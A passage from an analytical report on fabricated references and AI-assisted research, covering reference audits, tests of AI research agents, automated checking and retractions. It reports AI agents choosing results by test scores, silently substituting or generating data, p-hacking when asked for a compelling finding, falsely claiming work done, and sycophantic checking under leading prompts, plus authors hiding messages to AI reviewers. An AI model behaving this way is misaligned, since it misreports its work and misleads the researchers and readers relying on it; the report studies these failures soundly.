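Zhao and colleagues found that the rise in unmatched references was spread across many papers with a small share of them each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of references are unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half are unmatched rose by only 0.1. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. If paper mills or a few reckless authors were responsible for most of the rise, false references should be concentrated in a small number of very bad papers. The finding weakens the paper-mill explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a mill can also sell papers with one or two false references each.

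Zhao and colleagues paired each paper that had an unmatched reference with a paper from the same month and field that had none. They then compared the publication records of the papers' last authors, who in many fields are the most senior members of the team.

| Collection | Papers before 2023, compared with matched authors | Relative growth in output by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 62% fewer | 1.9 times |
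| bioRxiv | 63% fewer | 2.2 times |
| SSRN | 73% fewer | 3.1 times |
| PubMed Central | 27% fewer | 1.3 times |

Single authors and small teams cited non-existent works at higher rates than large teams. Authors who cited such works also had much shorter publication records than other authors, but by 2025 this gap had largely closed. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that AI lets inexperienced or sloppy researchers produce a lot of papers.

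The closing of the gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first column counts everything an author published before 2023 and the second compares that total with 2025 alone. Someone who began publishing in 2022 may have one paper from before 2023 and a professor may have forty, yet each may publish three in 2025. The gap would then close even if AI had changed nobody's output. The short publication records are still solid evidence that fabricated references are more common among newcomers.

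Careless use of AI may also give a small advantage in funding competitions to researchers who are already ahead, since panels look at citation counts. Some fabricated references name real researchers as authors. On arXiv, these researchers had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in papers with fabricated ones also leaned towards prominent researchers, probably because an AI tool suggested many of them.

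### What moderators and journals catch

Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, these contained fabricated references at about 4.5 times the rate of accepted manuscripts. The moderators don't look for false references, so they were probably reacting to other faults. Even so, 78.8% of the fabricated references were in manuscripts they accepted.

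Journals have the staff and reviewers to check references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there, even though each paper had been through an editor, reviewers and usually a round of revision. Of the audits, this one comes closest to measuring c directly.

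The 85.3% covers only published papers, so it leaves out manuscripts that journals rejected for false references. That may explain why publishers describe the situation differently. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (2026) that the software company Grounded AI finds roughly ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in published papers. The company's head thinks this shows that publishers catch a large share, but his company sells them the software. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. Perhaps journals reject the worst manuscripts and seldom look closely at the reference lists of the rest.

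Journal prestige gives only limited protection against fabricated references. In PubMed Central, the most cited tenth of journals had the lowest rate and the least cited tenth had the highest, but rates in the other tenths ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

### A smaller count from the same archive

Topaz began his own audit after his near miss. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) confirmed individual fabrications instead of estimating an excess. They searched four databases for 97.1 million references from about 2.5 million papers added to PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. A language model separated fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles, and human reviewers checked a sample of its decisions. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

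Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports the trend as the share of papers affected, while HealthDay reports it as the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
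| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The first measure rose about tenfold and the second more than twelvefold. One in 277 is about 36 papers in 10,000, so affected papers averaged about 1.6 fabricated references in early 2026, up from little more than one in 2023. One paper had 18 fabricated references in a list of 30.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the same archive had about 8,000 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. Much of the difference probably comes from a restriction that Practical Neurology mentions. Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper may well lack. They also tested how often a flagged reference was really fabricated but not how many fabrications they missed, so their total is a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' total depends on the background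 error rate having stayed constant. Both audits show an increase, and that finding is more trustworthy than either total.

Review articles had 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles, though much of this may be because they tend to have longer reference lists. Topaz and colleagues couldn't determine what caused the increase in fabricated references. They list paper mills, deliberate misconduct, uncritical use of AI and changes in which journals the archive covers as possible causes.

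Naddaf and Quill's analysis for *Nature* went beyond biomedicine. Grounded AI's software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found that 65 had at least one reference that matched no existing publication, 22 had suspect references that proved genuine, and 13 were unclear. If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference. In the Netherlands, the share of articles with such references has risen sevenfold since ChatGPT's release, according to Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026), an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's magazine.

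### Conference papers

Computer science conferences are a natural place to look for fabricated references because their authors took up AI tools early and their acceptance decisions matter a lot for careers. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 references, which 16 people checked by hand over about a month. They found at least one invalid reference in 604 papers (1.07%). About four-fifths of the invalid references were untraceable, and the others had wrong details.

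The yearly share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then jumped to 1.61% in 2025. If the share had stayed at its earlier average of 0.89%, there would still have been more than half as many such papers in 2025. A reader without the earlier data might have blamed AI for all of the 2025 cases.

The rise was sharper at three conferences on language processing. Naddaf and Quill describe an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from these conferences, which found a suspect reference in about 0.3% of papers in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. According to Tay, half of the affected papers came from the most recent conference.

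Estimates for a single conference can differ widely. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero found 100 fabricated references in just over 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, or about 1% of papers. Three to five referees had reviewed each paper. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) examined accepted papers from four conferences and concluded that roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025, and the same share at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, has at least two likely fabricated references. They also found likely fabricated references in award-winning papers.

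Russinovich and colleagues ignore wrong years and venues but count a real title with a substantially wrong author list as a failure, which may explain part of the gap between audits. An author who had tried to open the cited paper would probably have noticed a wrong author list as well as a nonexistent paper, so the broader definition is reasonable for measuring unchecked work. But because definitions differ, readers should compare years within one audit rather than levels between audits.

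### Habits that researchers admit to

The survey that Xu and colleagues ran alongside their audit suggests that the norm is still in place. Of the 94 respondents, 91.5% said authors are mainly responsible for accurate references, and about three-quarters called invented references a major problem or a critical crisis.

What people do is less reassuring. In the survey, 13 of 75 AI users (17%) cite AI-suggested papers without reading them, though some of those 13 may at least have confirmed that the papers exist. The survey's best-known figure, the 41.5% who paste in ready-made entries unchecked, has little to do with fabrication. Most respondents get their entries from Google Scholar's "cite" button, which usually gives a real paper, perhaps with a wrong detail.

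The answers are also not very consistent. Nearly 87% said they verify references, which is hard to reconcile with the number who paste them in unchecked. About two in five AI users said they often or very often come across invented references, yet 24 of the 30 reviewers had never suspected one in a manuscript. When respondents notice a suspicious reference, 44% either ignore it or check it without telling anyone.

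### What this says about competition

Newcomers' higher rates of fabricated references fit the idea that competition weakens checking, since people without a secure post have the most to gain from another paper. But it is equally plausible that newcomers lack the knowledge to spot an invented title or use weaker tools. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that free and low-cost models were probably not getting better at avoiding fabrication in legal citations. If the same holds in science, a researcher without a grant may produce more false references than a well-funded colleague who checks just as little.

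None of these audits measures funding pressure. Zhao and colleagues have data on publication records, team size, field and journal standing, but not on whether an author was applying for a grant or how long their contract had left. Xu and colleagues name time pressure as one reason authors copy AI-generated references, but didn't measure it.

The earlier example of a laboratory deciding whether to check a paper suggests that competition may matter less for checking references than for slower checks. Suppose looking up every reference takes one hour. When a paper takes 200 hours to produce, the laboratory gains by skipping the lookup if the expected penalty is below 1/201 of a paper, or about 0.5%. When AI cuts production to 50 hours, the threshold rises to 1/51, or about 2%.

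The actual penalty seems to have been lower than either figure. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected. Even if one unchecked paper in ten contained a fabricated reference, an author who skipped the lookup would have had only about a 0.16% chance of a correction or retraction. By this reckoning, skipping the lookup was worthwhile before AI too. It was also mostly harmless then, because someone who copied a reference without looking it up usually copied a real one. Fabricated references may therefore reflect an old habit more than a new decline in care.

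If a journal screens submissions and rejects every manuscript that contains a fabricated reference, the penalty in this example rises from 0.16% to 10%, which makes an hour of checking clearly worthwhile however fast the author writes. The organisers of ICLR, another leading AI conference, did something similar for 2026 by hiring GPTZero to screen submissions (Fortune, 2026). GPTZero flagged 9,000 references for checking by hand, and the organisers rejected the manuscripts that turned out to contain fabricated ones.

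To test whether competition itself affects how often references are fabricated, researchers would have to link reference lists to funders' records. They could then compare people who narrowly won a grant with people who narrowly missed it. Chance decides many of these cases, so the two groups should be similar at the outset. If the losers' later papers had more fabricated references, the need to keep competing would be a likely cause, though the winners' extra money for better tools could also explain the difference.

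### Whether better models will end the problem

The newest models invent far fewer references. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known tests of language models on 20 newer ones. In one of the original tests, from 2023, 55% of ChatGPT's references were fake. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other models still did. Turner (2026), summarizing their results in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, puts the best models at or close to zero.

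*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports much worse results. The models had no web search and produced references from memory. Between 10.2% and 98.4% of their responses contained a fabricated reference, depending on the model. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, largely because it declined to answer about half the time, and only one other model ever declined. In each developer's range, the smallest model did worst. The number of false references a researcher gets therefore still depends heavily on which tool they use and whether it can search.

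Training may also help the problem persist. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, and a false reference looks as good as a real one to a judge who doesn't look it up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that models may learn to invent references for this reason, and not only because they lack the right information. It cites a 2025 study in which commercial legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search a database before answering. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) reports a small test in which four AI systems wrote 36 academic-style documents. Stricter demands for citations went with more invalid references, so an author who insists that a chatbot support every sentence may make the problem worse.

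The audits can't yet show whether better models have helped. Topaz and colleagues' data end in February 2026, and given the usual delay before publication, most of the latest papers were written in 2025. The rate they found was still rising, though only from 51.3 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers, and seven weeks is too short to tell whether growth was slowing.

Automatic checks could remove most of the remaining false references, and Russinovich and colleagues ran theirs for about four cents a paper. But Badalova and Mayr (2026) found in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that current tools still make mistakes when references are badly extracted or databases have gaps, so a person has to confirm what they flag.

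If models stop inventing references, h falls to zero and r falls with it, regardless of c. Fabricated references could then become much rarer even if authors read no more of what they cite. Auditors would need another sign of unchecked work, and the obvious candidate is a real paper cited for something it doesn't say. Zhao and colleagues report that researchers are still developing reliable ways to detect this, because software has to interpret both the claim and the cited paper.

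## Tests of AI research agents and of automated checking

Fabricated references show only that nobody made one easy check. It is harder to tell whether anyone would catch a badly chosen analysis, and the best evidence comes from controlled tests, because the people running them know the right answer in advance. The tests cover two effects: AI agents can put errors into a paper that take a long time to find, and software can do some of the checking. It matters which effect is larger because, in the earlier laboratory example, the temptation to skip a check depended on how long it takes compared with producing the paper.

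### Two systems that write whole papers

In May 2026, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University told the World Conferences on Research Integrity that two AI systems had made up data and p-hacked, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, take a question in machine learning and carry out the whole project, from hypothesis to finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes the experiments behind the talk. The experiments used models from 2025, so the error rates are out of date, but the kinds of error are still informative.

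Luo and colleagues invented a task so that no model could have seen it in training. The systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes. One experiment looked at how the systems choose which result to report. Machine learning researchers normally compare versions of a method on validation data, then measure the chosen version once on separate test data. Choosing a version by its test score is a form of p-hacking, since some versions do well on the test data by luck.

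Luo and colleagues gave each system's scoring step five versions of a project, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then swapped the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and ran the scoring step again. A scoring step that ignored the test scores would make the same choices both times.

| Version chosen (200 trials each) | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, swapped |
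|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Both systems' choices followed the test scores, and those of The AI Scientist v2 did so strongly. This happened because the developers chose to let the scoring step read the test results, and they could remove this access.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues tested whether the agents cheated with the test data. They secretly gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test examples, so an honest method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. In those runs and one other, it had used only part of the data or generated its own, but it had not looked at the test answers. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of 20 runs, and in one of them the reason recorded in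 its logs was faster training or prototyping. Neither of the two resulting papers mentioned this, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes left it out too. This can fairly be called making up data, though it looks more like an undisclosed shortcut than an attempt to deceive.

Changing the prompt also changed which tests the systems chose. They had to pick four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its datasets from the easiest group when the prompt listed the best previous score on each dataset, and 18% when the prompt left the scores out. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, whatever they were.

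Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously", according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. He pointed out that such systems come with warnings that people must supervise every stage. NDTV notes, however, that researchers under pressure to publish may not check each step. To find a substituted dataset, they would have to open the code of a paper that looks finished.

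### Asking for a significant result

Most researchers give a general coding agent some data and a question rather than handing a whole project to one of these systems. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment in which Asher and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex would p-hack in this situation. The agents reanalysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The prompts varied in how they framed the research and how hard they pushed for significant results.

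Both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for a significant result, calling them scientific misconduct. But they searched systematically through many versions of the analysis when the prompt presented the search as a way to report uncertainty. The estimates rose most in studies whose design left the analyst more choices. The refusals are a weak safeguard, because an honest researcher might well ask for the range of defensible estimates.

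Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often newer agents report a false finding under a milder request. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome. They asked the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and encouraged it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. A test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one in 54% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

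Searching for the best-looking outcome accounts for much of this. The data had nine outcomes, each measured at two dates. If the 18 were independent, an analyst who tested them all and reported the smallest p-value would find something significant at the 5% level 60% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Opus 5.5's rate was close to 60%. GPT-6-Luna's was much higher, so it was probably also choosing among subgroups and control variables, which the instructions left open.

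A human analyst given the same request might do much the same, so the experiment is not strong evidence that agents are less honest than people. It matters for verification because the usual checks would find nothing wrong. Anyone who reran the agent's code would get the same p-value, and the code would correctly carry out the reported analysis. As with the NHANES papers, the error comes from the analyses that the agent tried or could have tried, but here a single author can produce it in an afternoon. In some runs the agents corrected for the number of tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they chose which tests to count after looking at the data.

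Political steering has become less of a problem. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which agents analysed whether immigration reduces support for welfare while playing a researcher for or against immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its role. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (Alizadeh et al., 2026) also found no reliable difference between neutral and biased prompts, though with only 20 runs for each. Yet GPT-6-Luna found something significant in 97 of 99 datasets without an effect. The newest agents still respond to requests for a finding that will impress someone, which is the pressure that competition for posts and grants creates.

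### Correcting for an agent's search

Agents do have one advantage over people here, which is that a checker can run them again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how far an agent's choice of analysis depended on its result. They draw many random subsamples of the data and run the original analysis on each. They sort the subsamples into those where it gives a p-value at least as small as the original and those where it doesn't. A fresh agent then gets each subsample with the original prompt, and they count how often it picks the same analysis. If a is that share in the favourable subsamples and b the share in the others, the corrected p-value is

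p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

When a and b are equal, the choice didn't depend on the result and p′ equals p. In one example with the immigration data, the agent reported p = 0.0123 and described its search in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". Fresh agents chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, so a is 0.158, b is 0.064, and the corrected value is about 0.03. The result is still significant, but the evidence is weaker than it looked.

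The table shows how the correction performs with GPT-6-Luna. For the second row, Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published studies and assigned the treatment at random after the fact, so it could have had no effect.

| Data | Agent's own p-value significant | Significant after correction | Test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98% | 5.1% | 5% expected |
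| Real studies, no effect | 97% | 5.9% | 5% expected |
| Simulated trial, smaller real effect | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trial, larger real effect | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removes nearly all the excess false findings but misses more real ones than a test chosen in advance. Each analysis needed between 240 and 640 further agent runs, so the check takes far more computing than the work it checks, though little human time. It also covers only what the agent did. If a researcher dislikes the result and asks for another try, nobody can rerun that choice. Writing down the analysis before the agent opens the data would avoid the whole problem, but it would also rule out the open-ended exploration that many people want from an agent.

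### Newer agents on harder projects

On longer projects the problems are more basic. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had agents write 15 papers each on open scientific problems, and each paper had to pass every item of an integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. No other agent passed on any. OpenAI's newer model did much better than its older one, which is a reason to expect improvement, but Opus 5.5, also a recent model, failed on most of its papers. None of the papers, including those that passed, met the standard that scientists in the field had set.

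In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), most of the integrity failures involved work that the agent falsely claimed to have done or numbers that contradicted its own records. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found mismatches between what coding agents planned, ran and wrote in a third of Kimi Code's projects, 21% of Codex's and 18% of Claude Code's. A typical mismatch was a comparison method that appeared in the plan but not in the code. Codex often described its papers as pilot studies, which kept fabrication low but meant that the papers didn't establish much.

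The percentages are rougher than they look. *Beyond fabrication* notes that nearly all the evidence on misreporting by agents comes from expert reviewers or a single AI judge. Its literature survey found no study that compared such verdicts, claim by claim, with those of people who didn't know the judge's decisions.

Agents also don't reliably act on problems they find in their own work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) ran agents on 100 research tasks and found reports in which the agent admitted a serious limitation in one section but left the headline result unchanged in another. It concludes that the check has to come from outside the run, because an agent reviewing its own work can note a flaw without acting on it.

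Co-authors usually do the outside check, and AI may make that harder too. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) describes teams that had to produce an empirical paper to a deadline with Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. The tools generated material faster than the teams could assess it together. Each member also worked in private chat sessions, so the others couldn't easily follow how a result was produced. This was a small pilot without a comparison group, but private chats could plausibly cause the same problem in any team, because people may barely remember the chats behind their results when a co-author asks about them.

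### Rerunning published analyses

The argument that AI reduces the work of checking research is strongest for reproducing a paper's results from its data and code, which takes people a long time. Brodeur et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, tried to reproduce 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the claims were reproducible, and 72% of the statistically significant estimates held up when the team varied the analysis. The project involved 347 researchers, about three per article, according to *PaperRepro* (2026), which presents a system of several AI agents to automate such work.

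An early experiment suggested that AI wouldn't help much in assessing whether research can be reproduced. For *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), Abel Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that worked without AI, could use it as they liked, or had to let it lead with as little guidance as possible. The AI-assisted teams did no better than those without AI, and both did much better than the AI-led teams. The experiment was a sound test of the tools of its time, but it is now mostly of historical interest because the coding agents that arrived in 2025 can open a folder of files, run the code, read the error messages and try again.

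By mid-2026, agents were doing so well on CORE-Bench, a standard test of rerunning papers' code, that *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats it as saturated. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports on Claude Code and Codex reproducing results from 54 papers with the original data and code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) set agents the harder task of writing the code themselves from a paper's description of its methods. GPT-5.4 in a particular software setup performed best, mainly because it did much more work on each paper, which also cost more. Wrong estimates usually resulted from incomplete descriptions of the methods, and less often from the agents' own mistakes. A failed reproduction caused by an incomplete description is useful to an editor even if the paper's result is correct, because a human reader couldn't have followed the description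 either.

The wording of the request also affects these checks. Vaughan's *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) reports that, in a reproduction test, a prompt implying that the paper was right raised Codex's accuracy on results that do reproduce from 62% to 74%, but lowered its detection of results that don't from 90% to 60%. Suppose an editor uses Codex to check 100 results, of which 85 are reproducible. With a neutral prompt, it wrongly faults about 32 good results and misses one or two of the 15 bad ones. With the leading prompt, it wrongly faults 22 and misses six. An author checking their own paper before submission is likely to write a leading prompt without noticing, and an author who wants the paper to pass has no reason to repeat the check with a neutral one.

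### Automatic checks on references and manuscripts

Reference checkers are simpler, and their main weakness is false alarms. In the manual check for *Nature*, 22 of the 100 suspicious publications were false alarms.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the journal responds. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts a year with 40 references each, that 0.3% of the references are fabricated, and that the software catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. It will flag 114 fabricated references and about 400 genuine ones. Checking them all by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 17 hours. But if the journal rejects manuscripts automatically, each honest author has a 33% chance of rejection (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 4%. Authors who cite old books, government reports or journals in smaller languages would face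 a higher risk, because the databases are more likely to lack those works.

The author is the best person to resolve a false alarm because they should have the cited work open. In the same example, an author who ran the checker before submission would face a false alarm on fewer than half of their papers.

Judging a paper's methods is harder for software. Luo and colleagues asked a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four kinds of flaw in papers by the two AI systems, half of which had the flaw. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. Given the code and the logs of everything the system had tried as well, it was right 74% of the time. Newer models would probably do better in both cases, but no model can find a discarded experiment in a paper that doesn't mention it. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals to require logs and code for research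 that AI systems carry out.

Accuracy of 74% is still too low for screening. The model caught 78% of the flawed papers and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one submission in ten had the flaw, the model would flag about 8 flawed papers and 27 sound ones in every 100 submissions. FabScore, from Chen, Zhao and colleagues, is more targeted. A coding agent takes each number in a paper and tries to trace it to the code, by reading the code or running it. An editor can confirm the verdict for each number, which is not true of a general opinion that the methods look weak.

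AI reviewers write general assessments of manuscripts, and these are mostly opinions. They can find real errors, as the Gemini case studies in mathematics showed, but their verdicts shift with things unrelated to quality, such as how an abstract is worded. Authors have exploited this by hiding messages to AI reviewers in their papers.

Telling an overly lenient AI reviewer to be harsh can make it doubt sound results. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of four studies: one with a clear effect, one with a well-supported null result, one too small to settle anything, and one whose apparent effect had another explanation. Each summary came with one of four instructions, from a neutral request to a demand for brutal criticism. The model never misjudged the clear effect under the neutral instruction, but under the brutal one it wrongly cast doubt on that effect in 29 of 30 responses, for example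 by calling the results suspiciously uniform. When told to look hard for positive signs, it described the study that was too small as good evidence of no effect in all 30 responses.

An AI model also did the scoring, and the four summaries were all variations on one invented study, so the exact rates may not carry over to other papers. Still, a reviewer that condemns sound work when told to be strict is of little use to an editor. An editor would learn more from seeing that a strict prompt and a lenient one produced the same answer than from either answer alone.

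### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a program called a proof checker, such as Lean, can verify a proof without relying on a model's opinion. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed logical rules, from axioms, definitions or results it has already accepted. Someone first has to write the proof in the checker's formal language, which used to take experts so long that few did it. AI agents now do much of this work. Their unreliability matters much less here than in data analysis, because the checker rejects wrong steps however convincing they look, so an agent can fail many times and still produce a correct proof.

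In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that it had a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, far more than any referee could check. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff formalized it in 24 days. The theorem is true, as specialists had long believed, but the agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, that decades of expert reading hadn't removed.

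Proof checkers also change the incentives in the laboratory example. An author can't save time by skipping the check, because an unchecked formal proof is unfinished. Readers don't need to know whether the author is careful or famous, because every proof goes through the same check.

A proof checker can't confirm that a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Mismatches usually come from definitions. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because natural numbers can't be negative. A formal claim that some difference is never negative may then be true automatically, and proving it would be uninformative. A definition can also accidentally describe objects that can't exist. Every statement about all such objects then has a valid proof, even if it looks false, because there are no counterexamples.

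People therefore still have to read the statement and all the definitions it relies on. For the classification of finite simple groups, this means the definition of a finite simple group and of everything on the list, which is serious work for a specialist but a tiny fraction of the work of reading the 15,000-page proof. They also have to check that the author hasn't added an extra assumption, though Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. The formal statement is more likely to differ from the intended theorem when one AI system writes both the statement and the proof, since a system that can't prove the intended theorem may succeed with an easier one that looks similar.

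### Checks that need more than the files

References, code and proofs are good candidates for automated checking because the information needed is in the paper, its files or a public database. Empirical studies also make claims about events outside the computer. If a researcher invents survey answers, an agent can rerun the analysis and still get the published numbers. Software can look for suspicious patterns, such as duplicated rows or averages that are impossible for the stated sample size, but a clean result proves little because anyone able to run those tests can also invent data that pass them. Confirming that the data are real requires outside evidence, such as the survey firm's records, a visit to the laboratory, or a new study that collects its own data.

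A rerun also cannot settle whether a study answers its question. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna the data from a famous 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had just raised its minimum wage, with restaurants in neighbouring Pennsylvania. The agent estimated that the increase had added about three full-time jobs per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025, or 0.043 after correction for the agent's search. A checker can confirm this arithmetic, but the estimate is the effect of the minimum wage only if New Jersey's restaurants would otherwise have changed in the same way as Pennsylvania's. Nobody observed what would have happened without the increase, so economists have to argue about it from what they know of the two states.

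An AI reviewer can take part in such an argument and may raise an objection that the authors missed, but the tests give little reason to rely on it. In Balani and Panda's experiment, the model never misjudged the study whose apparent effect had another explanation, under any instruction. But the experimenters had already thought to run the analysis that exposed the problem, and they included it in the summary the model received. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes the opposite case, in which an agent never considers a second hypothesis. In that case the logs contain nothing for an automatic checker to flag, and someone who knows the subject has to notice what is missing.

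## Retractions of AI-assisted papers

A reader may still catch an error that the author, the reviewers and any software have missed. If the journal then retracts the paper, it sometimes explains in the notice what the author used AI for and which check they skipped, details that a count of fabricated references doesn't include. Retraction Watch, a news site that also keeps a public database of retractions, often asks authors and publishers for their accounts. The six cases below are documented well enough to compare.

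| Paper | What AI did | Published | Time until retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review article in a Frontiers journal | Drew the figures | February 2024 | 3 days |
| Commentary in *PNAS* | Formatted the references and drew a figure | September 2025 | 9 months |
| Article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* | Helped the author find and understand sources | September 2025 | 8 months |
| Study of fertility in Hong Kong | Invented some of the references | October 2025 | 2 months |
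| Clinical photograph in the *New England Journal of Medicine* | Moved a ruler in the picture | April 2026 | 11 days |
| Editorial in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* | Not established | May 2026 | 6 months |

### References that nobody looked up

Editors at *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, noticed that a commentary about immune tissue in the ageing brain had citations they couldn't verify, according to 李 and 梅 (2026) in *谁的锅？* (roughly, "Whose fault is it?"). Most of the dozen or so references matched nothing in public databases. The two researchers who wrote the commentary said they had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed IDs, which identify articles in a large medical database, and asked it to format them as references. They didn't check the result before submitting. They had also generated a figure with AI, which separately broke the journal's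 rules.

These authors seem to have started with real papers, since they had the ID numbers, and they may well have read them. Reference managers reliably match an ID to a title by looking it up in a database. A language model without access to the database can only produce a plausible match, which may be wrong. The authors did not check the finished list against the papers they already had, which would have taken a few minutes.

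The Hong Kong study, by a doctoral student and a professor at the University of Hong Kong, traced 40 years of falling fertility in the city. The journal retracted it at the request of the professor, who was the corresponding author, because AI had invented some of its references. 李 and 梅 report that he also stepped down as associate dean of social sciences and gave up related research duties, and that the university said it would deal with the student under its disciplinary procedures. Both authors should have checked the references, and the consequences were the heaviest in any of the six cases.

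In the third case, the two editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* and their deputy wrote an editorial about attacks on academic freedom. *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that at least nine of its 31 references were to articles that don't exist, or had the wrong journal or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the three for details that would let it verify the references, and retracted the editorial on 12 November because their answers didn't settle its concerns, according to *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (Retraction Watch, 2026).

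Nobody has established that the editors used AI, although invented references are a common sign of it. Inexperience is a poor explanation, since journal editors know that references must point to real sources. The case also shows a gap in the usual checks, because nobody at a journal is in a good position to question papers by its own editors. A second check has to come from the publisher or from readers.

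### Peer review that failed as well

A high school student in Massachusetts, writing alone, argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that biased algorithms in the drug industry can make health care less fair. The journal withdrew the article because someone had manipulated the peer review and some of the references didn't exist (*Retraction*, 2026). The student had used generative AI "to identify and understand referenced sources", hadn't declared it, and hadn't adequately verified the sources before submitting.

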